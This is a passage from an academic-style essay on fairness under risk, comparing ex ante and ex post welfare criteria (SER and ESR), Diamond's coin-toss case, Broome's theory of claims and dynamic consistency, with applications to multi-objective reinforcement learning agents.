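If A is certain to receive the benefit, the observer gets it if they turn out to be A, which has a probability of 1/2. If a coin toss decides between A and B, the observer gets it if they are A and A wins, or if they are B and B wins, and the total probability is again 1/2. An observer who cares only about that total has no reason to prefer the coin toss.

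Grant and colleagues reply that the observer may also care where the chance comes from. They distinguish "accidents of birth", the imaginary lottery over who one turns out to be, from "life chances", the risks that actual people face. Harsanyi applied the independence axiom to every mixture of the two. Grant and colleagues apply it separately, so that each person satisfies it for life chances and the observer satisfies it for accidents of birth. The observer must also adopt a person's own preferences when imagining being that person. If, in addition, no policy is better for some people without being worse for others, the observer's score has the form

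$$V = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i(U_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the probability of being person $i$, $U_i$ is that person's expected utility, and $\phi_i$ is an increasing function. With $z_i = 1/2$ and a square root for each $\phi_i$, the sure gift scores 0.5 and the coin 0.71, exactly half their SER scores in the earlier table.

They then prove that the functions $\phi_i$ are concave if and only if the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth, and that the score reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum if and only if the observer is indifferent between the two. Harsanyi's reply therefore depends on assuming this indifference, which Diamond's supporters would reject. The theorem doesn't show that they are right to reject it, and it also allows the observer to prefer accidents of birth. If people are very averse to risk and the observer is almost indifferent to it, the observer might want most uncertainty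 settled before anyone is born, and would then choose the sure gift over the coin.

However, treating the two lotteries as equivalent would excuse favoritism. Suppose a hospital official gives the kidney to A because A is the official's cousin. By Harsanyi's reasoning, B has already had a fair chance because B had the same chance before birth of being the cousin, but few patients would accept that explanation.

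Epstein and Segal concede more to Harsanyi. They agree that natural and artificial lotteries can be equally fair, so that a second lottery may add nothing once nature has held a fair one. Harsanyi gave the example of a government that uses genetic engineering to redistribute people's genes at random, which most people would not consider an improvement. Epstein and Segal suggest that this is because people picture the situation before birth, when nature's own allocation was still random. From that point of view their second condition favours a random allocation over one that assigns particular genes to particular names. (Whether a planner who has tossed a coin has a reason to toss it again is a question about consistency over time.)

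### Unfairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome keeps expected utility theory and changes the description of the outcomes. A patient who loses a fair draw and a patient whom the hospital passes over both go without the kidney, but the second is also treated unfairly. If that treatment lowers B's welfare by $d$, the sure gift leads to $(1, -d)$, while the coin still leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1). Total welfare is $1-d$ with the gift and 1 with the coin, so even a utilitarian prefers the coin. For any symmetric and strictly increasing $u$, ESR also ranks the coin higher, as Diamond does, because $(1, -d)$ is worse than (1, 0).

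This proposal creates a measurement problem for a learning agent, because a run in which A gets the kidney can look the same whether the policy randomized or would always have chosen A. To distinguish the two, the reward would have to depend on the policy's probabilities, but ordinary rewards depend only on states and actions. The designer can solve this by making the coin toss an action whose result becomes part of the state. An agent that maximizes ESR would then toss the coin every time and would not need a randomized policy.

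A deeper worry is that redescribing outcomes can make the axioms trivial. If the utility of a run may depend on the policy that produced it, we can assign any policy score $W(\pi)$ as the utility of every run under $\pi$. The expected utility of $\pi$ is then $W(\pi)$, so ranking policies by $W$ ranks them by expected utility. $W$ could be the SER score, or a score that rewards the planner for favouring people whose names begin with A. If every difference between policies can count as a difference between outcomes, no planner can violate the axioms, and both Harsanyi's argument and Diamond's objection lose their force.

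So Broome's approach needs a limit on the differences that count. Unfair treatment seems a good candidate, because B's complaint about it doesn't depend on expected utility theory. But Bradley and Stefánsson note that the general idea doesn't settle exactly how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether this is possible without contradiction. One difficulty is that Harsanyi's axioms require a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including one that delivers "A gets the kidney by winning a fair draw" for certain, which is impossible because a draw that A is certain to win isn't fair.

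### Claims and the critics of lotteries

Broome also has a theory of what makes the treatment unfair, which Piller reconstructs and defends in *Treating Broome Fairly*. It rests on *claims*. A person has a claim to something when the reason for giving it to them is also a duty owed to them. A sick person has a claim to see a doctor, and a student has a claim to proper teaching. Someone who needs an onion for dinner usually has no claim to a neighbour's. People should satisfy claims, and they should satisfy them in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement is about fairness, which for Broome always concerns how one person fares relative to another.

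If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, the perfectly fair solution is to give it to neither. A lottery is second best, because it gives them equal chances but unequal outcomes, and giving the good to one of them without a lottery is the least fair. The benefit is usually important enough to justify a lottery. For example, a doctor should save one patient rather than none. But Piller thinks withholding the good is sometimes better, especially between competitors. Two children who disagree about a family outing might both rather stay at home than see the other's choice win by lot.

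SER doesn't reproduce this ranking. It gives a coin toss for the whole benefit the same score as a guaranteed half for each person, so it treats the lottery as perfectly fair. With an increasing welfare function, giving the good to nobody is never optimal under SER. SER is closer to what Piller calls the fair-share account, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager have defended. On that account, a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal chances. Piller objects that nothing is left over after a cake is divided, whereas one person still gets the whole good after two people have received equal chances. Broome's ranking therefore requires a formula that depends on both chances and outcomes.

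When claims are unequal, Broome suggests a weighted lottery in which stronger claims get better odds. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, and that a life is about a thousand times as important. Hooker sees no reason to hold a lottery that gives the second person a 1 in 1,000 chance, and thinks it completely fair to let the stronger claim win. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery here, because it would be much more unfair if the weaker claim won. He thinks lotteries make sense when claims are nearly equal. If one of two workers has done very slightly more of a task and only one can go home early, it would be odd for the other to have no chance.

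What SER recommends in Hooker's example depends on what the designer measures. If the two components are the benefits at stake, 1,000 for the life and 1 for the finger, the sum of square roots is highest when the dying person gets the medicine with a probability of 1000/1001. This is almost exactly the lottery that Hooker rejects. Logarithmic Nash welfare recommends a fair coin, since

$$\log(1000\,p) + \log(1-p)$$

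is highest at $p = 1/2$. But suppose that the components are total welfare, with a value of 0 for death, 1,000 for full health and 999 for life without the finger. Then both functions give the medicine to the dying person for certain. A designer who applies Nash welfare to benefits alone could therefore end up with an agent that tosses coins between lives and fingers.

Other critics question lotteries even when claims are equal. Tim Henning doubts that anyone is obliged to hold one, and neither he nor Peter Stone accepts that a chance of a good can substitute for the good itself. A patient who loses a fair draw dies, just like one whom the hospital passed over. Piller argues that both critics attack the fair-share account, which they mistake for Broome's. According to Piller, Broome needs only the claim that giving people equal chances is one relevant way of treating them equally, and doesn't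 need chances to be valuable.

This correction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the critics' doubt. If a chance that comes to nothing is worth nothing to the person who had it, someone still has to explain why it matters that people had equal chances. If no such explanation exists, ESR is right to be indifferent in Diamond's case.

### How people value their own chances

Bradley and Stefánsson assume the ex ante Pareto principle and work out how averse to inequality the planner must be to prefer the coin toss. The *certainty equivalent* $c$ is the sure amount that each person considers as good as their prospects under the coin toss. The *equality equivalent* $e$ is the amount which, if both people had it, the planner would consider as good as the unequal sure gift. The coin toss is as good as $(c, c)$ by the Pareto principle, and the gift is as good as $(e, e)$ by definition. The planner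 therefore prefers the coin toss if and only if $e < c$, so the planner must be more averse to inequality than the individuals are to risk.

For example, suppose the prize is \$100 and the planner adds up the square roots of people's money. The gift scores 10, the same as \$25 each, so $e = 25$. If Ann and Bob are neutral about risk, an even chance of \$100 is worth \$50 to each of them, and the planner prefers the coin. If they each evaluate gambles by the expected square root of their money, $c$ is also \$25 and the planner is indifferent. If they are more cautious than that, the planner should give the money to one of them outright. If the numbers in Diamond's own example are utilities from gambles, $c$ is 0.5 by construction, so any planner with some aversion to inequality prefers the coin.

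Some theories of risk make the condition hard to meet. In *rank-dependent utility theory*, a person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, for example by treating a probability of $p$ as if it were $p^2$. An even chance of a kidney is then worth only a quarter of a kidney to each patient. The coin toss has a total value of 0.5 and the sure gift has a total value of 1, so a planner who adds up the values avoids the lottery. With the sum of square roots, the two policies tie at 1, and only a planner with a stronger aversion to inequality would toss the coin. Some versions of the theory give extra weight to small probabilities instead. A planner who maximized total value might then hold a lottery among three patients but accept a loss to avoid one between two.

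Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which chances are goods in themselves, with diminishing marginal value. If raising a patient's chance of a kidney from 0 to 50% is worth more than raising it from 50% to 100%, an even chance might be worth 0.6 of a kidney. Giving two patients an even chance each is then worth 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to one of them outright, so even a planner who adds up the value of people's prospects will toss the coin.

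The evidence for this assumption comes from an unrelated puzzle. Bradley (2014), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, considers an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are either all black or all yellow. If the two cases are equally likely, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3, and a bet on black wins with probability 2/3 or 0, which also averages 1/3. In Daniel Ellsberg's original experiment, where the mix of black and yellow was unknown, most people preferred to bet on red. Bradley assumes that they would do the same here, and shows that this makes sense if raising the chance of winning from 0 to 1/3 is worth more to them than raising it from 1/3 to 2/3.

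But the urn example shows at most how people choose, and other theories can explain the same choices. Bradley himself says neither attitude to chances is more rational than the other. For the hospital, the question is whether a chance is good for a patient. Bradley and Stefánsson maintain that it is, whether or not the patient wants it, and Henning and Stone deny this.

If people value chances differently, the best lottery may also be biased. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this for a planner who maximizes total good, and they expect the bias to favour the person for whom the marginal value of chances falls faster. But it can also favour the other person. Suppose that a chance $p$ of the kidney is worth $p^{0.5}$ to Ann and $p^{0.8}$ to Bob. The marginal value of chances falls faster for Ann, but the total is highest when her chance is about 1/3. Small chances are worth so much to her that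 the planner gains more by giving the rest to Bob.

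## Equal chances with unequal outcomes, and the conflict with the Pareto principle

In Diamond's example, one person has to go without the benefit whatever the planner does. In many other problems, the planner could give each person a share instead of tossing a coin. If the coin toss gives both people even slightly higher expected welfare than sharing, SER with a strictly increasing welfare function ranks the coin toss above sharing. Some researchers who work on fairness in reinforcement learning consider this a serious fault and use ESR to avoid it, but ESR sometimes selects a policy that gives everyone worse prospects.

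### Policies that are unequal in every run

Fan and colleagues compare two policies for an agent that serves two users. One returns (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always returns (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. With Nash welfare defined as the geometric mean of the two users' returns, the random policy scores 0.5 under SER and the steady policy scores 0.5 − ε, so the random policy ranks higher. But one user gets nothing in every run of the random policy, so the Nash welfare of each run is zero. Fan and colleagues choose ESR so that a policy doesn't count as fair if it is unfair in each run and balanced only across runs.

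ε doesn't have to be small for ESR to favour the steady policy. Because the random policy scores 0, the steady policy would still win if it gave each user 0.01, one-fiftieth of what they would expect from the random one. This extreme result comes from Nash welfare, which can't rate any outcome lower than one that leaves somebody with nothing. With the sum of square roots, every run of the random policy scores 1, and the steady policy has to give each user more than 0.25 to beat it.

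Fan and colleagues open with the example of a logistics company whose agent maximizes the number of deliveries. Service to some locations worsens and stays poor day after day, and when the engineers raise the reward for those locations, the agent neglects others. The example is a good argument for a non-linear welfare function, but not for choosing ESR over SER. A location that the agent neglects in every run also has a low average, so SER with Nash welfare would correct the problem too.

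Chouaki and colleagues make a similar argument about teams of agents. In their example, two agents each choose *a* or *b*, and both receive the same reward vector.

| | Agent 2 chooses *a* | Agent 2 chooses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses *a* | (1, 1) | (0, 11) |
| Agent 1 chooses *b* | (11, 0) | (5, 5) |

If both agents always choose *b*, the product of the two objectives is 25 under either criterion. If they randomize equally between (11, 0) and (0, 11), the average is (5.5, 5.5), so the SER score is 30.25, while the ESR score is 0. The agents need a shared coin to carry out this policy, since they must always choose different actions. Even without a shared coin, some randomness can raise the SER score. If each agent independently chooses *a* a tenth of the time, both objectives average 5.05, for a product of about 25.5.

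In another of their examples, the randomness comes from the environment, so ruling out randomized policies wouldn't help. With numbers in place of their symbols, one action returns (5, 5) for certain and another returns (0, 10) or (10, 1) with equal probability. The risky action has an average return of (5, 5.5), so it scores higher than the certain action under SER, 27.5 to 25, but lower under ESR, 5 to 25.

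Chouaki and colleagues give the practical example of a group of power plants that supplies a city's districts. They argue that every district needs adequate service every day, and that the public won't accept a schedule that achieves this only on average.

The conclusion seems right, but the reason may have little to do with fairness between districts. A household can't run its refrigerator today on yesterday's surplus, so each district would prefer 5 units of electricity every day to an even chance of 11 or none. The ex ante Pareto principle then favours the steady option too, as with the cautious pair in the discussion of Sen's objection. So does SER once the designer replaces units of electricity with utilities. The example supports ESR only as a way to handle rewards that don't measure what people care about. The two criteria really conflict only if the numbers are utilities that already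 include each person's attitude to risk.

### Equal prospects or equal outcomes

Welfare economists usually stipulate equal chances. In *Inequality and Uncertainty*, Adler and Sanchirico (2006) imagine a vaccine that benefits most people but kills a few. They ask whether a policymaker who cares about inequality should be reassured that everyone is equally likely to die. She should be on the ex ante view, because everyone has the same prospects, but on the ex post view the equal risk makes no difference, because some people are certain to die while others benefit.

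Mongin and Pivato credit the same writers with an example in which only equality is at stake. Either A gets 3 and B gets 1 for certain, or a coin toss decides which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. Total welfare is 4 in every case. Expected welfare is (3, 1) with the sure option and (2, 2) with the coin, so with the sum of square roots SER ranks the coin higher, at 2.83 to 2.73. But the gap between A and B is 2 with the sure option and 4 with the coin, however it lands, and ESR ranks the sure option higher, at 2.73 to 2. The two criteria therefore give opposite rankings here, whereas in Diamond's case ESR was indifferent. The Pareto principle doesn't rank the two options, because A has better prospects with the sure option and B with the coin.

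Choosing a different welfare function doesn't remove the disagreement. Adler and Sanchirico start from two equally likely outcomes, (40, 60) and (80, 20). They consider a policy that moves 20 units from the poorer person to the richer one in the first outcome and 10 units in the second. The outcomes become (20, 80) and (90, 10), both more unequal than before. But expected welfare changes from (60, 40) to (55, 45), which is more equal. Any function that favours transfers from richer to poorer people therefore rejects the policy under ESR and accepts it under SER.

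### When both people would expect more

The conflict with the Pareto principle arises when the coin toss is better for both people in expectation. In Adler and Sanchirico's main example, one policy raises the welfare of either Janet or John by 900, with equal probability, and another raises the welfare of both by 400. Each expects a gain of 450 from the random policy and would choose it. But if both start at zero and the planner adds the square roots of their welfare levels, the random policy scores 30 in either outcome and the certain policy scores 40, so ESR selects the certain one.

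Mongin and Pivato give a case in which both options are random. One option, the wide gamble, leads to (9, 81) or (81, 9) with equal probability. The other, the narrow gamble, leads to (25, 64) or (64, 25), also with equal probability. The scores are again sums of square roots.

| | Each person's expected welfare | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gamble | 45 | 13.42 | 12 |
| Narrow gamble | 44.5 | 13.34 | 13 |

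Under ESR the planner chooses the narrow gamble, although both people expect more from the wide one.

Each person loses only half a unit of expected welfare here, but the loss can be much larger. The wide gamble has an ESR score of 12, the same as a guaranteed 36 each, so the planner would give up almost 9 of each person's 45 expected units to avoid it. For Janet and John, the planner would prefer any guaranteed gain above 225 each to a gamble with an expected gain of 450 each.

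As with the life and the finger, it matters whether the designer counts only the benefits at stake or people's total welfare. If Janet and John each have a welfare of 1,000 before the decision, the random policy scores 75.2 and the sure one 74.8, so ESR agrees with them. (The switch comes at a starting level of 612.5.)

ESR respects the Pareto principle in every case only if the welfare function is linear, so switching to another nonlinear function wouldn't avoid the conflict. Adler and Sanchirico find that every function that favours equality violates the principle in some cases. Fan and colleagues require that a welfare function rise when welfare moves from a better-off user to a worse-off one without reversing their positions (the Pigou-Dalton principle). Combined with ESR, this requirement makes the violation unavoidable. Their list of desirable properties also includes Pareto optimality,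 but only for outcomes, so a function can satisfy it while ESR violates the Pareto principle for prospects.

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, use almost the same example to argue against ESR. A single agent chooses once among three actions with rewards of (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its utility is the sum of square roots. ESR selects (0.4, 0.4), which scores 1.26 against 1 for either of the others. But an equal mixture of the other two has an expected reward of (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both objectives. Lin and colleagues count this as an inconsistency. SER avoids it if the utility function is strictly increasing in every objective. (With the minimum of the two as the utility function, even SER can select a dominated policy, since it ranks (0.4, 0.4) level with (0.4, 0.9).)

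The same pattern is used as evidence for ESR in one paper and against it in another, partly because the components mean different things. For Fan and colleagues they are users, while for Lin and colleagues they are the goals of one agent, such as a traffic controller that has to balance throughput against fairness between queues. As with the left and right shoes, a single user can have good reasons to prefer a policy with lower averages, because the combination within a run matters. The objection is stronger when the components are people, because each of them has something to lose from worse prospects, but ESR is also most appealing as a standard of fairness in those problems.

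### Does agreement before the draw bind the planner?

The economist Marc Fleurbaey accepts violations of the Pareto principle where risk leads to inequality. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), he imagines an adviser who ranks final outcomes exactly as the planner does but also knows how chance will turn out. If the adviser would recommend the same policy however chance turns out, the planner can work out the advice beforehand and should follow it.

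This argument favours the narrow gamble. Its outcome scores 13 however chance turns out, while the wide gamble's scores 12, so an adviser who knew the result would always recommend the narrow one. A planner who defers to both people's expectations therefore picks the wide gamble, which is certain to turn out worse by the planner's own standard.

Fleurbaey's example is a change in climate that either benefits the high latitudes and harms the low latitudes, or does the reverse. Suppose that two regions each have a welfare of 50, and that the change would lead to (90, 10) or (10, 90) with equal probability. Each region's expected welfare stays at 50, so the change has no effect on SER, even though either outcome is clearly worse than (50, 50) under the same utility function. If the outcomes were (92, 10) and (10, 92) instead, each region's expected welfare would rise to 51, and the change would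 increase SER.

According to Fleurbaey, ex post egalitarians usually justify overriding the agreement of everyone affected on the grounds that people's expected utilities leave out the inequality that results from taking the risk. Adler and Sanchirico argue similarly that Janet and John each consider only their own welfare, while the planner also considers how welfare is distributed, so it would be surprising if the planner always agreed with them. Adler and Sanchirico also point out that Janet and John would no longer agree after the draw, because no outcome of the random policy is better for both. One would have 900 instead of 400, and the other would have nothing.

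This last point is weak on its own, because it applies equally to insurance. Two homeowners who agree to share the cost of any fire may both improve their prospects, but if one house burns down, the owner of the other would have been better off without the agreement. Nobody would conclude that the agreement had no authority. The ex post view also depends on the claim that inequality is bad in itself, or that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. With either claim, the ex post view can accept insurance because it makes outcomes more equal.

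### For whose sake

Adler and Sanchirico raise the obvious objection to their own view, that the ex post planner sometimes opposes everyone she is supposed to serve. A defender of the ex ante Pareto principle can ask for whose sake she does this, since everyone affected has better prospects under the policy she rejects.

One argument against the wide gamble is that somebody is certain to end up with 9, and that person would have at least 25 under the narrow gamble. The planner knows this in advance, although nobody can say who the person will be. A defender of the wide gamble can reply that the same person also had an even chance of 81, and that whoever would have got 81 loses at least 17 under the narrow one.

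Which side is right depends on whether it matters that nobody knows who will be worse off. If A were certain to be the poorer one, the choice would be between (9, 81) and (25, 64), and most egalitarians would accept a loss of 17 for B in return for a gain of 16 for A. The gambles add only uncertainty about who will be poorer. An ex post planner thinks this uncertainty should not affect the decision, while a defender of the Pareto principle has to explain why it should reverse it. The natural explanation is that each person's chance of being the richer one has some value, which is the point at issue in the dispute over Diamond's coin.

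Another argument for the Pareto principle is based on agreement. Adler and Sanchirico sketch a contract theory on which a policy is right if self-interested people would agree to it, and such people would agree to anything that improves everyone's prospects. They object that the leading contract theorists don't reason this way. Rawls is concerned with the distribution of goods such as income, not welfare, and the philosopher Tim Scanlon allows the parties to have aims beyond their own interests. The objection doesn't refute the theory, but it does mean the theory needs a defence of its own.

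On democracy, they note that a policy can improve everyone's prospects without anyone having voted for it, and that people may vote for reasons other than their own welfare. They add that autonomy has no independent weight within *welfarism*, the view that only people's well-being matters, which their article assumes. A designer who isn't a welfarist can't use that reply. If users understood a gamble and accepted it, overriding them is harder to justify than if the designer had only calculated that their expected rewards would rise. In all the examples in the reinforcement learning papers, the designer only makes this calculation and never asks the users.

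The objection is hardest to answer when no inequality can arise. Adler and Sanchirico consider a society with one member, Robinson Crusoe. A planner who applies a square root to Crusoe's utility will refuse some risks that Crusoe would rather take, and no worse-off person benefits from the refusal. The same can happen in a larger society if everyone is sure to end up equally well off. Adler and Sanchirico say some readers may accept this as justified paternalism. For those who don't, they suggest functions that give more weight to whoever is worse off but are otherwise linear. These functions add no caution when everyone is equal.

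Fleurbaey considers the overriding hard to justify in such cases and proposes a more general remedy. For each outcome, find the *equally distributed equivalent*, the welfare level that would be just as good in the planner's view if everyone had it, and then average these levels. With square roots and two people, it is

$$e(x) = \left(\frac{\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}}{2}\right)^2$$

The wide gamble scores 36 and the narrow one 42.25, so the planner still overrides both people there. But if everyone has the same welfare in every outcome, $e$ equals that welfare, and the planner maximizes each person's expected welfare. The geometric mean that Fan and colleagues use already has this property, so their version of ESR overrides people only where inequality is possible.

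Fleurbaey acknowledges the practical drawback that people unaffected by a decision can change it. Suppose two people face a choice between a sure 30 each and a coin toss that gives both of them 100 or both of them 0. The average of $e$ is 30 for the sure option and 50 for the coin toss. Now include a third person who has 2,500 whatever happens. With square roots averaged over all three, the sure option scores about 413 and the coin toss 411, so the planner chooses the sure option, overriding the two people whose welfare is at stake. Fleurbaey is concerned about past generations, whose welfare the planner would have to estimate before making a decision about the living. A designer who adopts his remedy must likewise decide whose welfare to include in the function, and whether to include people the system will never affect.

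## Consistency over time once a lottery has been drawn

Suppose a planner tosses a coin to decide whether A or B receives a benefit, as Diamond recommends, and A wins. Before handing over the benefit, the planner recalculates the SER score from the present position, using the product of the two welfare levels as the welfare function. Giving the benefit to A now leads to (1, 0) for certain, with a product of 0. Tossing again gives each of them an expected welfare of 0.5, with a product of 0.25, so the planner tosses again. The same calculation applies after every toss, so neither A nor B ever receives anything.

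In each calculation, the planner wrongly assumes that the next toss will be the last, and it keeps tossing even if each toss wastes some of the benefit. With the product, handing over the benefit always scores 0, so any toss that leaves some of the benefit scores higher. With the sum of square roots, handing it over scores 1 and a toss that leaves a fraction $c$ of it scores $\sqrt{2c}$, which is higher when $c$ is above 1/2. The planner would therefore keep tossing even if each extra toss wasted almost half of the remaining benefit.

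The problem arises only if the agent has time to reconsider between the draw and the delivery. An agent with a randomized policy normally draws an action and takes it in the same step, so it has no time to reconsider. But a taxi that has picked one of two neighbourhoods at random may need several steps to get there, and if it plans again before each action, as in tree search, it can change its destination on the way. An agent that carries out its initial policy gives the benefit to A, because that policy was to toss once and reward the winner.

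### Why ESR avoids the problem

Let $h$ stand for what has happened up to some moment, such as the coin landing heads, and let $P(h)$ be its probability. The two scores then break up differently:

$$\text{ESR} = \sum_h P(h)\,E[u(G)\mid h], \qquad \text{SER} = u\Big(\sum_h P(h)\,E[G\mid h]\Big)$$

Under ESR, a choice after $h$ affects only the term for $h$. The plan that maximizes the total therefore maximizes each term as well, and an agent that recalculates after $h$ has no reason to depart from it. (The agent does have to remember its accumulated return, as in the enlarged-state recursion.)

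SER averages returns across histories before applying $u$, so the value of a choice after heads depends on what would have happened after tails. At the start, the plan to reward the winner has an average return of ½(1, 0) + ½(0, 1). A planner that recalculates after heads drops the tails term and applies $u$ to (1, 0).

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, point out that an ESR planner is consistent but has no strict preference, before or after the draw, about how to divide the chances between two equally deserving households. The planner could toss again, but with the sum of square roots, even a tiny drawback to doing so would be a reason not to.

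### The mother who tosses once

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives the best-known defence of sticking to a lottery's result. In its example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Abby wins the toss. Ben points out that, by his mother's own preferences, another toss would be better than giving Abby the treat. His mother replies that he has had his chance.

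Machina argues that risks people have already borne still count. Ben assumes that the best choice depends only on what can still happen, which is the independence axiom applied over time. His mother rejected that axiom when she preferred the coin toss, so she has no reason to accept it now. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) apply the same reasoning to fair procedures in general and note that the planner needs no outside device to enforce the plan.

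*Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2025) gives another reason not to toss again. If the mother gives Abby the treat only when Abby wins twice, Abby's overall chance is 1/4 and Ben's is 3/4. The product of their chances falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, so the second toss makes the procedure less fair.

This works only if the mother would not have done the same for Abby. If Abby had lost, she could have made the same argument as Ben, and a mother who always tosses exactly twice still gives each child an even chance. An objection to that policy must rest on the delay or on Abby's claim as the winner. Broome holds that lottery winners have a justified complaint if a later lottery ignores their win, while the philosopher Gerard Vong denies this. Le Blevennec agrees with Broome, arguing that winners can have a legitimate reason to complain even when other considerations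 outweigh it and they say nothing.

### Hammond's argument for expected utility

The economist Peter Hammond uses consistency over time to argue for the axiom that the mother rejects. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers decision trees, diagrams in which each branching point is either a choice or a chance event. The argument has two main assumptions:

- At any point in a tree, the agent chooses as it would if the tree began there.
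- Only consequences matter, so the agent makes equivalent choices in two trees that offer the same lotteries over consequences.

Take three lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$. In one tree, chance leads with equal probability to $r$ or to a choice between $p$ and $q$. By the first assumption, an agent that prefers $p$ to $q$ when those are its only options will also choose $p$ here. In another tree, the agent chooses before the chance event between an even mixture of $p$ and $r$ and an even mixture of $q$ and $r$. The possible results are the same as in the first tree, so by the second assumption the agent must choose the mixture with $p$, which is the independence axiom. Adding the condition that behaviour varies continuously with the probabilities, Hammond concludes that the agent must maximize expected utility.

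SER fails this test in the repeated toss. Let $p$ be a coin toss between A and B, $q$ a sure gift to A, and $r$ a sure gift to B. With the product as the utility function, SER ranks $p$ above $q$, by 0.25 to 0. Mixing each of them evenly with $r$ reverses the ranking. The mixture with $p$ gives A and B chances of 1/4 and 3/4, which scores 0.1875, while the mixture with $q$ gives each a chance of 1/2, which scores 0.25.

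ESR passes the test for any welfare function. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) needs further assumptions to derive a sum of individual welfare functions. One is that only each person's own distribution of consequences matters, not whether people do well together or at each other's expense. Expected logarithmic Nash welfare satisfies this assumption, but the expected geometric mean does not.

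Hammond warns that planners who reject expected utility risk revising their plans although nothing unforeseen has happened. This is true of a planner who recalculates SER, and foreseeing the revision doesn't always help. Bradley and Stefánsson add a third person, R, to Diamond's case. The planner can give the good to R, or toss a coin between B and G, which slightly reduces what the winner receives. If the winner loses 2% of the good and the planner adds the square roots of each person's expected amount, the toss scores 1.4 and giving the good to R scores 1. Once the coin has landed for B, giving B the good scores only 0.99, so the planner gives it to R instead. A planner who expects this will give the good to R at the start and avoid the loss from the toss, although the toss scored higher.

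Bradley and Stefánsson consider this too pessimistic, since people do successfully use coin tosses to treat each other fairly. They argue that having a chance benefits B and G however the coin lands, and that returning to R would destroy that benefit. Perhaps more simply, B and G had a chance only if the planner was going to act on the result, because a planner who always returns to R holds no lottery between them.

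So Hammond's argument shows that a planner can't combine SER, recalculation from the present, and reliable planning, but it doesn't show that SER is the one to give up, because his assumptions rule out Machina's view from the start. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes the related point that such arguments can't show an agent to be irrational if it values prospects in their own right and not only for the outcomes they may lead to.

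### When the planner makes the judgement

Timing can also change a decision when the planner tosses no coin. In the earlier example, half of all runs lead to state X, where two people get (9, 1), and half lead to state Y, where the planner chooses between (4, 4) and (1, 9). Before the draw, the best choice in Y under SER with the product is (1, 9), because it makes the overall average (5, 5). If the planner instead waits until it knows the state is Y and considers only what follows, it chooses (4, 4), whose product is 16 rather than 9. The second person's expected return at the start is 5 if the planner judges before the draw and 2.5 if it judges afterward.

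*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) proves that only utilitarian rules are Pareto optimal and avoid such effects. It excludes the effects with a linearity condition, which in terms of timing requires that people's expected welfare be the same whether society decides before or after the uncertainty resolves. A utilitarian chooses (1, 9) in Y at either time, since its total of 10 is more than 8.

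A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that nobody expect less from an early decision than from a late one. Utilitarian and egalitarian rules can satisfy it together with Pareto optimality and the requirement that removing unchosen options not change the choice. The product fails even concavity, because the first person in the example expects 6.5 from a late decision and 5 from an early one.

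ESR with the product chooses (4, 4) at either time, but it is not utilitarian. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality for prospects, as the three-action problem showed.

### What a learning agent has to store

For a learning agent that uses SER, the simplest remedy is to compute a policy once and follow it without recalculating. The policies from the visit-frequency program work this way because they already specify an action for every state and step. The agent can follow such a plan without the resolve a person might need. But if something happens that the model left out, such as A no longer needing the benefit, the agent has to plan again, and starting from scratch would bring back the repeated toss.

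To plan again consistently, the agent needs a record of past chances. Let $P$ be the initial probability of the history that has actually occurred. Let $c$ be the part of the average return that later choices can't change. It includes the expected returns of the histories that didn't occur, weighted by their probabilities, and $P$ times the return collected so far. If $m$ is the expected return from now on, with any discounting counted from the start, the agent should maximize

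$$u(c + P\,m)$$

After the coin lands for A, $P$ is 1/2 and $c$ is (0, 1/2), since B would have received the benefit if the coin had landed the other way. Giving the benefit to A leads to (1/2, 1/2), with a product of 0.25. Tossing again leads to (1/4, 3/4), with a product of 0.1875, so the agent gives A the benefit.

The accumulated return alone would not be enough, because it is (0, 0) whichever way the coin lands. The agent also has to know what its policy would have done after the other result. If it had planned to toss again after a win for B, $c$ would be (1/4, 1/4), and a second toss would be the best choice under the formula after a win for A too. The record therefore has to include the rest of the original plan, or at least its expected returns. A system that restarts after the toss without this record sets $P$ to 1 and $c$ to zero, and goes back to tossing.

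A drawback of this kind of consistency is that the agent gives hardly any extra weight to someone who has had terrible luck in the current run. After ten fair coin tosses, $P$ is 1/1024, so the agent's actions in this run barely affect the overall average. The agent therefore acts almost as if each person's welfare had a fixed weight.

A designer can write past lotteries into the outcomes instead of tracking what might have happened, much as Broome does with unfairness. The state would record who took part in a draw, at what odds, and who won, and the reward would include a loss to the winner if the agent ignored the result. An ESR agent can then handle the lottery like any other event. The designer still has to decide how far back the record goes, the difficulty Harsanyi raised with the lottery of birth. ESR without such a record requires the least memory of chances, but it leaves the agent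 indifferent between the coin and the sure gift in Diamond's case.

### An experiment with lottery tickets

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people keep to a lottery that they have made fair. In a San Diego laboratory, 702 participants divided lottery tickets between pairs of poor Kenyan families, and the family with the winning ticket received a \$10 donation. A computer had already allocated ten of the 20 tickets. If it had given eight to family A and two to family B, a participant could equalize the families' chances by giving two of the remaining tickets to A and eight to B.

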